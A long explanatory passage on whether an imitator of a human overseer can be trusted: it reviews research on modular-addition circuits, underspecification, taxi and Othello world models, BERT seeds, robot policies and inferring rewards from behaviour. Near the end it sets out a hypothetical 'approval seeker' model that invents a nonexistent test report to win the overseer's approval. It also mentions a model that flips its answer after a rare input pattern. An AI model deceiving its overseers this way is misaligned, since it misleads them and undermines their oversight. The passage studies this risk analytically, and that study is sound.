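cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866

sin(a + b) = sin a cos b + cos a sin b = (−0.866) × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5

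The point (0.866, 0.5) lies at 30 degrees. To choose an answer, the network scores each number by how closely its direction matches the point's. The number 1 gets a score of 1, and its neighbors 0 and 2 each get 0.866.

The Pizza algorithm instead averages the two points, giving (0.25, 0.067), which lies inside the circle at 15 degrees, half the correct angle. Other pairs that add up to 1, such as 0 and 1 or 5 and 8, have their midpoints on the same line through the center. The network therefore only has to identify the line, or pair of opposite pizza slices, that contains the midpoint. It does this by doubling the angle, using the approximation |cos t| − |sin t| ≈ cos 2t. The difference of the absolute coordinates is 0.25 − 0.067 = 0.183, and the same calculation on axes turned by 45 degrees gives 0.095. The point (0.183, 0.095) lies at about 27 degrees, closer to 1 than to any other number.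 The scores are 0.206 for 1, 0.183 for 0 and 0.174 for 2, so the answer is right but the margin is smaller.

Clock has to multiply coordinates of the two inputs, which a transformer can do with attention, the part that combines information from different positions. Pizza needs only averages and absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily produce, but it has trouble when the two inputs are opposite each other on the circle. On a 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the center of the circle, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, so the network cannot use the midpoint to determine whether the answer is 8 or 10. With p = 59 no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some are close to it, and the networks compensate by using several circles with the numbers in different orders.

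Zhong and his co-authors examined two trained networks, one with ordinary attention and one whose attention they had fixed to treat both inputs equally. When they isolated single circles in the fixed-attention network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 percent of the variation in its logits and the Clock formula about 75 percent. They then cut both networks down to their three main circles. The network with ordinary attention still answered every sum correctly, while the other network's accuracy fell to 91.4 percent, or about 300 wrong sums.

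The two networks agreed on the top answer in every case before the cut, so they are a trained example of how systems with identical answers can respond differently to modification. Their full distributions over answers already differed, though, because a Pizza network's confidence depends on how far apart the two inputs lie on the circle.

### How different are the two algorithms?

A later paper, *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025), questions whether Clock and Pizza are distinct, describing both as versions of one strategy, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. The exact theorem lets one identify a number between 0 and 90 from its remainders after division by 7 and by 13. For example, if the remainders are 3 and 10, the number must be 10. A network does something similar when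 each circle narrows the answer to a set of candidates and the circles together leave only one. The paper proves that the number of circles needed grows only with the logarithm of p, and reports logarithmic growth in trained networks of several designs.

On this view, Clock and Pizza are different ways to program the same algorithm. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that trained networks do not use the Clock at all. They downloaded the networks Zhong's group had published and examined the inputs to all the neurons that work with one circle. If the supposed Clock network had already added the angles, these inputs would trace the rim of a circle. Instead, the inputs filled a disc, as averaging predicts, and looked nearly identical to those in the Pizza network. The supposed Clock network also responded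 most strongly when its two inputs were close together, which Zhong's group had treated as a sign of a Pizza network.

This is strong evidence against the original description of the Clock network, because it comes from the same trained weights. But the networks are not all alike. One that received its two inputs side by side, rather than added together, arranged them on a torus, the surface of a doughnut. And networks that shared a geometry in one layer still differed in accuracy after the same cut.

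Researchers have not settled on one account. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (Nguyen, 2026) cites the unifying account but still presents Clock and Pizza as two solutions to the same task. As late as October 2026, *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* treats the Clock as the established mechanism.

Much of the disagreement is about the level of description. The networks narrow down the answer in the same way but fail in different ways, so they can be called the same or different. The dispute also shows how hard it is to establish which algorithm a network uses. Zhong and his co-authors had complete access to tiny networks, and the mathematics of the task is well understood, but other researchers still disputed their description of the algorithm two years later, and an overseer's imitator would be much harder to describe.

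### The same picture from two networks

Modular addition has few possible queries and a tidy structure for a network to discover. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compares networks that draw pictures. Each network receives a pixel's position and its distance from the center, and returns a color. The picture therefore shows the network's answer to every query at once, and the outputs of each neuron in the network form a picture too.

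One of their networks, which draws a skull, came from Picbreeder, an earlier experiment that evolved networks through open-ended search with no fixed target picture. The researchers then used stochastic gradient descent, the usual method of adjusting weights step by step to reduce a loss, to train another network to reproduce the skull. This second network learned to produce the same image, so in the terms of imitation training it is an imitator that matches the imitated system on the entire query distribution.

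The neurons in the two networks nevertheless looked very different. The evolved network came close to building the skull from parts that each did one job. In the trained network, Kumar and his co-authors found what they call a fractured entangled representation. "Fractured" means that the network splits one concept across several disconnected pieces, and "entangled" means that pieces with different jobs interfere with each other. They compare it to a program full of copied code, where fixing one copy leaves the others unchanged.

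The difference mattered when the weights were swept through a range of values. Networks closer to the evolved kind were much better at varying the picture's underlying concepts. If the same holds under further training, a correction to a fractured imitator may not carry over to other queries, as with the model that stored three separate answers. The paper gives the example of a model with separate machinery for arithmetic in calculus and in physics, where improving one would leave the other unchanged.

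The evidence for this comes from a toy domain. The evolved network also came from a long and unusual search, so the comparison doesn't show which feature of that search made the network orderly. Kumar and his co-authors say that variants of gradient descent might avoid the problem, and they offer the extension to large language models as a hypothesis. But the result is hard to dismiss for imitation, because researchers could inspect the whole function and still learned little about the computation that produced it.

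### How much freedom the function leaves

Braun and his co-authors work out this freedom exactly for deep linear networks, which only multiply and add. The simplest such network multiplies its input by one weight and then by another. Weights of 2 and 3 give the same function as weights of 0.1 and 60, since both pairs multiply the input by 6. In larger networks, any invertible matrix can transform the hidden layer without changing the function, as long as the next layer undoes the transformation. The resulting representations are equivalent by the standard of Nielsen and her co-authors, because a linear map connects them.

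The hidden layer can also carry information that the task does not require, as long as the next layer cancels it out. If another network has discarded that information, a linear map cannot recover it from that network's hidden layer. Braun and his co-authors used this freedom to choose weights that made the hidden representations of a set of items form the outline of an elephant, without making the answers any worse. The training data fully determine the pattern of similarities between hidden representations only for some solutions, including those with the smallest weights.

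They then ask what would favor the orderly solutions. Tolerance to noise in the weights does. Tolerance to noise in the inputs does not, and neither does good performance on new data, since in these networks the solutions with the lowest possible error on a second dataset include arbitrary-looking ones. In the two-weight network, a small error in either weight shifts the output by that error times the other weight. If both weights have errors of the same typical size, the expected squared error in the output is roughly proportional to the sum of the squared weights, which is 13 for the weights 2 and 3, and about 3,600 for 0.1 and 60. Both networks would pass the same held-out test perfectly, but only the first would still work well after someone disturbed its weights.

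Networks with ReLU neurons can also produce the same outputs from different hidden activations. The researchers trained one on handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images formed a picture of two elephants, without changing its predicted labels on the training set. They had to force this result by optimization, so it shows only that such solutions are possible. Their theory makes no assumption about the learning method, so it can't be used to estimate how often ordinary training produces them either.

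### Do representations converge as models grow?

There is also evidence that training leads different networks to similar representations. In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which is that models increasingly represent the world in the same way as they become larger and more capable, even when their designs and training data differ. If they are right, the strange solutions may be possible in theory but rare in practice.

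Some of the work above supports this. In 2025, Nielsen and her co-authors trained twenty networks at each of several widths on an artificial classification task. As the width grew from 16 to 256 neurons, the networks' outputs became closer under the stricter distance measure, and their representations became more similar. The studies of modular addition found the same geometry in networks that earlier researchers had considered fundamentally different.

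How much models appear to converge depends on the measure. Nielsen and colleagues report that Huh and his co-authors found limited convergence with standard linear measures and stronger alignment when they compared nearest neighbors. A nearest-neighbor measure checks whether the inputs closest to a given input in one model are also closest to it in the other. The four-answer example shows why the two kinds of measure can give different results. Cats lie among cats in both models, so a measure that compares only close neighbors could show near-perfect agreement even though the models arrange the four groups differently. Such evidence is therefore compatible with the theorem about small KL divergences.

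Enlarging the students' embeddings from two dimensions to ten, the same as the teacher's, did not help in the bird experiment either. Students trained on KL divergence soon matched the teacher's accuracy on the classes, but the attributes remained almost unreadable. The range of sizes and the model were both small, so this result is weak evidence about the largest systems.

Kumar et al. are skeptical of the general idea. They list Huh et al.'s paper among the works behind a belief that representations improve with scale, and object that better performance does not have to come from better representations. Braun et al. take a position in between. They think shared representations may arise because training favors solutions that tolerate noise in the weights, or because developers penalize large weights. But they attribute this to inductive bias and conclude that, without a specific reason,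 nobody can assume that networks with the same function have the same representations.

The evidence is even more indirect for an imitator of a human overseer. Similar representations in two neural networks would not show that either network resembles the person whose answers it learned. Even a perfect match in representations would not determine the answers, because the same representations can support different functions, as Braun and his co-authors show. For example, reversing the sign of every weight in the final layer of a yes/no classifier would flip every answer without changing anything before that layer.

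## Equal loss and different answers on new queries

Networks that compute differently may also answer differently on new kinds of queries. Researchers test this by giving such queries to models that do equally well on ordinary test queries.

### Taxi routes through Manhattan

Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained transformers to give taxi directions in Manhattan, which can be checked against a street map. Each training example gives an origin and a destination, then the compass direction of every step and an end marker. The model learns to predict the next item. The imitated system was a program that generated routes on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. One version of the program took the shortest path, another took the shortest path after randomly changing street lengths to mimic traffic, and a third wandered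 at random. The researchers trained a separate model on each version's routes.

The three models gave valid routes for 96 to 99 percent of new origin-destination pairs, and the shortest-path model found the true shortest path in 97 percent of cases. All three also scored 100 percent, after rounding, on the next-token test, which gives a model part of a test route and checks whether the turn it ranks first is legal.

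This test is weaker than an imitation loss because it considers only the model's top choice. Vafa and his co-authors prove that a model has the whole map right if, after every possible route, it gives positive probability to exactly the legal turns. But a near-perfect score guarantees very little, just as a small KL divergence guaranteed little about embeddings. They illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has seven columns and, say, 1,000 rows, where play continues until the board is full. A program that picks columns at random, regardless of the board, makes a legal move in more than 99 percent of positions, because columns are rarely full. Suppose two boards differ only in the first column, which holds 500 discs on one board and 501 on the other. Both boards allow the same moves until 499 more discs have gone into that column, which is then full on the second board but has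 room for one more disc on the first.

The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s, makes this idea general. If two states of a rule-governed system really differ, some sequence of steps is possible from one and impossible from the other, but the sequence may be long. Vafa and his co-authors based two tests on the theorem:

- The compression test gives the model two different routes that reach the same intersection on the way to the same destination. Any continuation the model accepts after one route, it should also accept after the other. It accepts a continuation if it gives every step a probability above 1 percent. The researchers sampled 30 continuations per pair of routes, and a single mismatch counted as a failure.
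- The distinction test gives the model routes that lead to different situations. It checks whether the model can tell them apart by the continuations that the street map allows from only one of them.

They also tested detours. While the model gave directions, they replaced its chosen turn with a random legal one at a fixed rate, always leaving a route to the destination.

| Training routes | Next-token test | Compression test | Valid routes, no detours | Detours at 1% of steps | Detours at 10% | Detours at 75% |
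|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 99% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 96% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

Sequences in the shortest-path data average about 40 items, so when 1 percent of steps are detours, roughly one route in three contains a detour. With these detours, the shortest-path model's failure rate rose from 1 to 31 percent. A single detour therefore seems to have been enough to make the model fail on most of the routes that contained one.

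On the distinction test, the two shortest-path models recognized only 20 and 24 percent of the continuations that separate one situation from another, while the random-walk model recognized all of them. These low scores are weak evidence of poor imitation, because even a perfect copy of a shortest-path program would score badly. It would give almost no probability to legal turns that lead the wrong way. The detour test is fairer, since a route planner would plan again from wherever the taxi ended up.

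The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's directions. Their algorithm took 6,400 of the model's routes, used real streets whenever possible, and added a false street only when the directions required one. Even the random-walk model's map contained streets with impossible orientations and others that would have to pass above nearby streets. To check whether random errors could explain this, the researchers corrupted correct routes at the model's error rate. The map they drew from those routes was much closer to the real one, so the model's errors were not just random mistakes in following a correct map.

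For the maps, the researchers picked origins and destinations evenly from all intersections instead of following the pattern of real taxi trips. That change alone reduced the share of valid routes from over 95 percent to between 65 and 80 percent.

### Othello, and a second look at the taxis

Vafa and colleagues found a similar split in two existing models that predict moves in Othello, a game played with discs on an eight-by-eight board. One had learned from championship games and the other from synthetic ones. Both had performed about equally well on earlier tests. On the compression test, which here uses different openings that lead to the same board, the synthetic-game model scored 98 percent and the championship model scored 0. When the researchers replaced 10 percent of the moves with random legal ones, the synthetic-game model completed 97 percent of its games without an illegal move,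 compared with 5 percent for the championship model.

A likely reason is that strong players avoid most legal moves, so championship games contain few positions that follow from bad moves. Anyone who imitates an expert overseer likewise sees few examples of how to recover from mistakes, because the overseer rarely makes them.

The models in these experiments had learned from different data, which could explain all the differences between them. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) removed that explanation by training four transformers on the same random-walk routes with different objectives. The first predicted only the next item. Two others also predicted several items ahead, in different ways, and the fourth predicted both the next item and its own next internal state.

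All four models scored 100 percent on the next-token test, but their implied maps differed visibly. The fourth model's map had few false streets, and most of its errors were local. On compression, the model trained with the standard objective scored 65 percent, the two that looked further ahead scored 64 and 32 percent, and the fourth scored 71 percent. With detours at 75 percent of steps, the standard model produced valid routes 85 percent of the time, the two that looked further ahead did so 95 and 87 percent of the time, and the fourth did so 95 percent of the time.

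Teoh and his co-authors invented the fourth objective and report one figure per method, so the exact ranking is less secure than the finding that the models differ. Compression scores also don't closely match performance on detours. The model with a compression score of 32 percent handled detours slightly better than the one with 65 percent. A developer who wants to know how an imitator handles detours should therefore test it on them.

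### One hundred runs with different random seeds

Models trained on the same data with the same objective can still disagree. In a classic demonstration, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of BERT, a 2018 language model that is tiny by current standards, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same pretrained network and differed only in the random starting weights of a small classifier on top and in the order of the training examples.

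On the standard test, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent, and two copies gave the same label to 93.1 percent of the sentence pairs on average. The researchers then used a diagnostic test in which shared words are misleading. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply that the lawyer visited the doctor. On pairs with the subject and object swapped like this, accuracy ranged from 0.0 to 66.2 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

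Sampling noise cannot explain a range this wide. The scores on swapped sentences had a standard deviation of 17 points, and chance would contribute at most 5 points even if the test had only 100 sentences. On ordinary test queries, however, noise can account for much of the variation between runs. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports 1,000 training runs of the base version of BERT on a different language task. The error rates had a standard deviation of 0.80 points on the test set, but the paper estimates that it would be only 0.21 with unlimited similar queries. For a larger version of BERT, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08 points, so most of that variation came from real differences between the runs.

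According to *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023), McCoy's more successful copies used the grammar of the sentences, while the others treated a sentence more or less as an unordered bag of words. On most ordinary sentence pairs, the two strategies give the same label.

Machine learning researchers call this underspecification. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) defines a training procedure as underspecified when it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. The paper distinguishes this from a structural conflict, in which the training data favor a rule that is wrong elsewhere, so every model that fits the data well fails there. McCoy's results include cases close to both. Copies disagreed widely on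 swapped sentences, but on passive sentences none scored above 4 percent. Nearly all of them labeled "The student stopped the doctor" as following from "The student was stopped by the doctor."

D'Amour and his co-authors also give an example from epidemiology that needs no neural network. In a standard model of an epidemic, each infected person infects β others per day at first and stays infectious for D days. Early on, cases grow exponentially at the rate

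r = β − 1/D

Suppose health officials measure growth of 10 percent per day. Both β = 0.2 with D = 10 and β = 0.6 with D = 2 fit this measurement. The two versions predict the same early case counts but different outcomes for the rest of the epidemic, because early on each infected person infects βD others in total, which is 2 in the first version and 1.2 in the second. Without intervention, about 80 percent of the population eventually catches the disease in the first version and about 31 percent in the second.

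### A robot arm that does not start

In *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?* (Cowling, 2026), the imitated system is a person. The person steered a low-cost robot arm by remote control to pick up a green ball from between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling used 12 to 200 of these demonstrations to train policies, which are models that take camera images and joint positions and output the next movements. There were four kinds of policy (ACT, Diffusion Policy, SmolVLA and π0.5), and the last two began from pretrained models. Cowling then compared the policies' errors on 25 held-out demonstrations with the results of 930 attempts by the real arm.

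The policies minimize different losses, so Cowling compared them by action error, the average difference between the joint movements a policy produces and those the demonstrator made. With 200 demonstrations, the ranking by action error was almost the reverse of the ranking by success. The version of Diffusion Policy trained on unedited recordings had the lowest error, but it succeeded in only 3 of 110 attempts across all its training sizes.

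Part of this reversal comes from how error was measured. Errors grow as a policy predicts further ahead, and Cowling scored ACT over 100 steps but Diffusion Policy over only 24. SmolVLA and π0.5 allow a fair comparison because both predict 50 steps. With 200 demonstrations, their errors were almost equal at 4.98 and 5.11, but SmolVLA succeeded 38 percent of the time and π0.5 succeeded 73 percent of the time.

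Nearly all of that gap came from attempts in which the arm never left its resting position. Once the arm had started moving, the success rates were 71 and 73 percent. The arm failed to start in 47 percent of SmolVLA's attempts overall and 96 percent of the unedited Diffusion Policy's, but in none of ACT's or π0.5's. Held-out demonstrations cannot reveal this failure, because the demonstrator always moved. The loss on them may even favor a policy that holds still, because an unedited recording begins with a short pause, during which holding still matches the demonstrator perfectly.

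The success rates are also noisy, because most of the trained policies made only ten attempts each, which leaves an uncertainty of about 15 percentage points either way. Cowling found no reliable link between action error and success among policies of the same kind that had learned from the same demonstrations, but with so few attempts, a weak link could easily have gone unnoticed. The differences among ACT's random seeds could also be due to chance.

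SmolVLA's seeds differed by more than chance would predict, but not by a wide margin (p = 0.04 over all training sizes). With 200 demonstrations, four seeds had action errors within about 1 percent of each other but started the arm in 2, 3, 6 and 10 of their ten attempts. If all four had the same chance of starting it, a spread this wide would occur less than 1 percent of the time, though Cowling chose this training size as an illustration. The result resembles McCoy's, but with a 2025 model and real movements instead of sentence labels.

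The change in lighting explains some of the failures, but not all. Cowling ran the tests in a dimmer room than the one in the recordings, so the images looked different. The unedited Diffusion Policy started in 2 of 50 attempts in dim light, and the same policies started in 16 of 50 in brighter light. The study is good evidence that held-out error can miss a common failure, but it covers only one task on one robot, so it can't show how often this happens in robotics.

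### Which additional data help

More of the same data sometimes reduces these differences a great deal. ACT succeeded in 1 of 40 attempts after 12 demonstrations and in 37 of 40 after 100. Teoh and his co-authors trained for six passes through the taxi data, where the original study had used one. With the standard objective, their model scored 65 percent on the compression test, compared with 50 percent in the original study, though other details of the training may also have differed.

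More queries can separate two candidates only if the candidates answer some of them differently, so no amount of data from a query distribution on which they always agree will help. By the rule of three, a developer needs about 196,000 random queries for a 95 percent chance of catching the imitator that flips its answer after a rare 16-bit pattern.

In the epidemic example, early case counts from a hundred more cities would determine the growth rate very precisely but still not distinguish the two versions. Measuring how long patients stay infectious or counting cases later in the epidemic would distinguish them.

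In the taxi experiments, the plain shortest-path data contained 2.9 million routes and the noisy shortest-path data 31 million, but the model trained on the noisy data handled detours no better. The random-walk data had only about three times as many routes as the noisy data, and the two models were the same size, yet the random-walk model handled detours far better. The extra routes may have helped, but the more important difference is probably that random walks, unlike shortest paths, include wrong turns and what can follow them.

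Test queries also have to be long enough. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next turn after two routes to the same place, the random-walk model scored 100 percent on the compression test. When they compared longer continuations, it scored 50 percent. More one-turn queries would have made the 100 percent figure more precise without revealing the problem.

For BERT, it would be useful to add training sentence pairs for which relying on grammar gives a different label from relying on shared words. More pairs on which both strategies agree would not determine which one BERT learns. For this reason, McCoy and his co-authors suggest training sets that cover a wider range of linguistic phenomena.

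In the robot study, Cowling cut the pause from the start of each recording and retrained Diffusion Policy. Success rose from 2 of 40 attempts to 34 of 70, while the held-out scores became slightly worse, although the scores before and after the cut come from different video frames. To catch the failure before a real trial, a developer would need images of the resting arm paired with the demonstrator's first movement, which ordinary recordings don't supply.

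In all these cases, researchers chose the revealing queries because they suspected what might go wrong. Without a suspicion, a developer can train several imitators with different seeds, look for queries on which they disagree, and run the imitated system on those. This would have exposed the failure on swapped sentences, where the accuracy of McCoy's copies ranged from 0 to 66 percent. It would have helped little with the passive sentences, because nearly all the copies gave the same wrong answer.

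## Why matching actions do not settle motivations

Nobody can try every query, so people who rely on an imitator often predict its untested answers from what it seems to be trying to do. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) argues that actions alone cannot show what an agent wants. The paper is about whether a machine could learn what people want by watching them, but the argument applies to any agent whose choices someone observes. By this argument, even if the overseer wants to help and the model has so far answered as the overseer would, those answers alone do not show that the model wants to help too.

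### Planners and rewards

An agent's policy is the rule that determines what it does in each situation. Armstrong and Mindermann treat the policy as the result of two parts, a reward function and a planner. The reward function scores every action in every situation by how much the agent wants it. The planner turns the reward function into a policy, and it contains all of the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the policy, so any planner and reward function that together produce it could explain it.

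Suppose a commuter takes an umbrella when it rains and leaves it at home when it is dry. At least three pairs explain this:

| Planner | Reward in rain (umbrella / none) | Reward on a dry day (umbrella / none) | Choice in rain | Choice on a dry day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the highest reward | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | Umbrella | None |
| Anti-rational: picks the lowest reward | −1 / 0 | 0 / −1 | Umbrella | None |
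| Fixed habit: ignores the reward | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | Umbrella | None |

The first commuter wants to stay dry without carrying an umbrella for nothing. The second wants the exact opposite and always fails, and the third wants nothing. On a rainy day, helping the first commuter would mean handing over the umbrella, while helping the second would mean hiding it.

The same trick works for any policy and any reward function, because some planner will always produce that policy from that reward. So even an observer who knows everything a person would ever do can't rule out any reward.

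This is a problem for a machine meant to serve that person. Suppose that under some reward the best possible plan earns B, the worst earns W, and the machine's plan earns V. The machine falls short of the best plan by B − V. If the true reward is the negative of the assumed one, it falls short by V − W. The two shortfalls add up to B − W, which is the largest possible shortfall under either reward, so whatever the machine does, at least one of them is half that size or more.

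### Why simplicity does not pick the intended pair

When several theories fit the data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. One might hope to do the same here, since it seems contorted to say that a commuter longs to get soaked and always fails. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

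Adding one short instruction, which applies the planner to the reward, turns a program for any pair into a program for the policy. So no pair can be much shorter than the policy itself. The fixed habit comes close to this limit because it consists of the policy and an instruction to ignore the reward. If the shortest program for a person's policy has 1,000,000 bits and each extra instruction takes 100, then every pair takes at least 999,900 bits and the fixed habit takes at most 1,000,100. Another pair is about as short. Its planner takes the highest immediate reward, and its reward is 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else, so it implies that a person who falls down the stairs wanted to fall.

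Given any pair of planner and reward, one can also reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner reverse it back. This adds only a few bits even if the original pair was correct, so a preference for simplicity barely distinguishes what a person wants from its exact opposite.

Armstrong and Mindermann also argue that the intended pair is longer than the degenerate ones, because it has to separate what people want from the mistakes they make. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The intended pair would have to record the size of every such bias. People also disagree about which choices are mistakes, and one person's view can change with the order of the questions. The policy does not settle these disagreements, so the intended pair must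 contain extra information. Armstrong and Mindermann present this step as a conjecture and support it partly by pointing out that nobody has found a simple recipe for telling wishes from mistakes.

One could reject several of the argument's premises. Program length depends on the programming language, and someone could invent a language in which the intended pair has a one-symbol name. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore consider only languages in which a few basic operations, such as negation, take little space. This restriction seems fair, but they have no general definition of a reasonable language.

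Being close to the shortest program is also a weaker result than it may seem, because a standard simplicity prior halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit. If double negation adds 10 bits, the original pair is about 1,000 times as likely as the negated one, and the theorem doesn't rule this out. But in the umbrella example, the negated pair needs only "lowest" in place of "highest" and a few minus signs. An advantage that depends on how briefly those changes can be written in a given language isn't evidence about what anyone wants. The fixed habit is a different case, because the prior favors it over the intended pair only if the conjecture is true. Otherwise, the two are roughly tied.

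A more natural objection is that a planner must respond to the reward, which would exclude the fixed habit. The anti-rational planner would remain, and excluding it requires assuming that people tend to get what they want. Armstrong and Mindermann don't object to such assumptions, which they call normative. They think people must share some, since people often agree about each other's wishes. They claim only that these assumptions don't come from observing behavior.

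Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Armstrong and Mindermann sketch a proof that similar degenerate pairs survive if the measure also counts running time. Limiting the length of the reward alone favors the fixed habit, whose reward is zero everywhere. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long would still allow a hybrid pair, which could treat the person as acting from habit in half of all situations and as wanting whatever they do in the other half.

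The remaining premise is that the observer sees only behavior. Armstrong and Mindermann give an example in which looking inside the agent might help. Alice is playing poker against Bob and calls with a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat. She may want to win his money, or she may have concluded from his confidence that he holds that hand and want to flatter him by letting him win. In the first case, her algorithm estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. In the second, it estimates that chance from Bob's behavior and calls if it is below one half. An observer who could read the algorithm could tell which motive she had, provided that the variable labeled as her chance of winning really represented it. The variables in a brain or a neural network have no labels, so the observer would first have to establish what each one represents.

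### What several environments can settle

Inverse reinforcement learning is the study of how to infer rewards from behavior. When the agent's planner is known, its methods can identify which rewards fit the behavior. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, characterized all the rewards for which a given policy is optimal. A reward fits if, in every situation, the agent's chosen action leads to at least as much total future reward as any alternative, with later rewards discounted. Many rewards usually pass this test, and a reward of zero everywhere always does, because it makes every policy optimal.

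Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, divide the ambiguity into two kinds. One, which they call representational ambiguity, is mostly a matter of units. For example, rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 lead to the same choices in every environment as rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1, so no experiment could distinguish them, and there is no need to.

Experimental ambiguity is more serious, but experiments can remove it. Suppose an agent in a maze always takes the shortest path to square x, and the path from some starting points runs through square y. The agent may value only x, or it may also value y a little. A researcher can rebuild the walls so that x is 11 steps away and y only 4. If the agent now goes to y, it must value y.

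Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter who can set up any environment can find the whole reward function, up to a choice of units. The experimenter first finds the best and worst states by having the agent choose between pairs. For every other state, the agent chooses between staying there forever and a gamble between the best and worst states. If it is indifferent when the gamble has a two-thirds chance of the best state, that state's reward is two-thirds of the way up from the worst to the best. Many of these tests can run in the same environment, so finding the rewards of 100 states to an accuracy of 0.01 takes only about 20 environments. A single environment can be much less informative. In simulated mazes where the largest reward was 10, the best estimate from one maze was still wrong by more than 5 on some square.

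Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, consider agents that choose better actions more often but not always. How often they choose an action shows how strongly they prefer it, so their behavior is more informative than that of an agent that always picks the best one. Even so, many rewards fit the behavior in a single environment. If the agent takes action a in state s with probability π(a | s), the rewards that fit are exactly those of the form

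f(s, a) = λ ln π(a | s) + v(s) − γ × (average of v over the states that a leads to)

Here λ measures how random the agent's choices are, and γ is the discount factor, which sets how much a reward shrinks for each step of delay. The function v gives the total future value of being in each state, and an observer can choose it freely. With 50 states, the behavior leaves 50 numbers undetermined.

For example, suppose an agent moves between rooms A and B, and at every step it is equally likely to stay or move. It may be indifferent to everything, or it may receive a reward of 1 for staying in A, 10 for moving from A to B, 0 for staying in B, and −9 for moving from B to A. With a discount factor of γ = 0.9, being in A is worth 10 more than being in B, and that advantage is worth 9 when it is one step away. In A, staying is therefore worth 1 + 9, which equals the 10 for leaving. In B, moving is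 worth −9 + 9, which equals the 0 for staying. The agent's strong preferences cancel exactly, so it behaves as if it had none.

If the same agent becomes less patient, with γ = 0.5, the advantage of A is worth only 5 one step later. Staying in A is then worth 6 and leaving is worth 10, while in B staying is worth 0 and moving is worth −4. With λ = 1, the agent leaves A 98 percent of the time and stays in B 98 percent of the time. A truly indifferent agent would behave as before. Cao and his co-authors prove that two discount factors or two environments generally suffice to determine the reward up to an added constant, provided they differ enough. If they are nearly alike, small errors in the measured behavior can become large errors in the inferred reward.

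These results depend on strong assumptions. Cao and colleagues assume that λ is not negative, which rules out an agent that prefers worse actions. Without this assumption, the same behavior would also fit the reward −f, because reversing the signs of λ and v in the formula turns f into −f. Observing the agent in more environments could not test the assumption, because an anti-rational agent with the negated reward acts the same as the rational agent in every environment. The results also require that the reward stay the same when the environment changes and that the observer know the agent's policy in each environment, whereas a developer has only a sample of answers.

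The biggest assumption in applying inverse reinforcement learning to an imitator is that the imitator pursues a reward at all. An economist who assumes that shoppers roughly maximize something has a lot of experience to go on. A network that maps queries to answers might maximize nothing, or different things on different kinds of queries. Inverse reinforcement learning would still produce a reward function for it, because some reward fits any policy. But that reward would be a good guide to the network's behavior in new situations only if the network really worked by pursuing a reward.

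### Three imitators with the same training answers

Even if a developer grants all of this and assumes that the imitator pursues its goal rationally, the training answers can leave the goal open. Consider three imitators of the same overseer:

- The helper looks for the answer that is most useful to the person asking.
- The predictor works out what the overseer would say and says that.
- The approval seeker looks for the answer that the overseer would rate highest.

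Suppose that on every training query the overseer knows the most useful answer, gives it, and would rate it above any other. Then all three imitators give identical answers and have the same loss.

The three models would answer this invented query differently. An engineer asks whether a certain type of bolt is strong enough for a footbridge. The overseer relies on a handbook that lists it as strong enough, and the overseer always adds that a colleague should check the calculation. All three models have learned from other text that the manufacturer recalled these bolts last month, which the overseer hasn't heard. The helper tells the engineer not to use them. The predictor says they are strong enough and a colleague should check the calculation. The approval seeker says they are strong enough and cites a test report that doesn't exist, because the overseer likes answers with sources and can't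 check this one.

This is Amin and Singh's experimental ambiguity, and the bolt query serves the same purpose as the second maze. In the maze, the researcher only had to watch where the agent went, but here the developer also has to know which answer is useful, and the overseer would mark the helper's answer wrong. If the developer added such queries to the training data with the overseer's answers, the loss would penalize the helper.

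The example also shows that two of the meanings of a faithful copy can conflict. The predictor gives the same answers as the overseer but doesn't share the overseer's wish to help the engineer. The helper shares that wish but knows more, so it gives a different answer. A model that knows more than the overseer therefore cannot always match both the overseer's answers and motivations. Developers who use imitative amplification want the predictor, because their safety case depends on the model answering as a human with access to the model would. Developers who want to benefit from the model's knowledge need something closer to the helper, and the approval seeker suits neither group.

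### The direct translator and the human simulator

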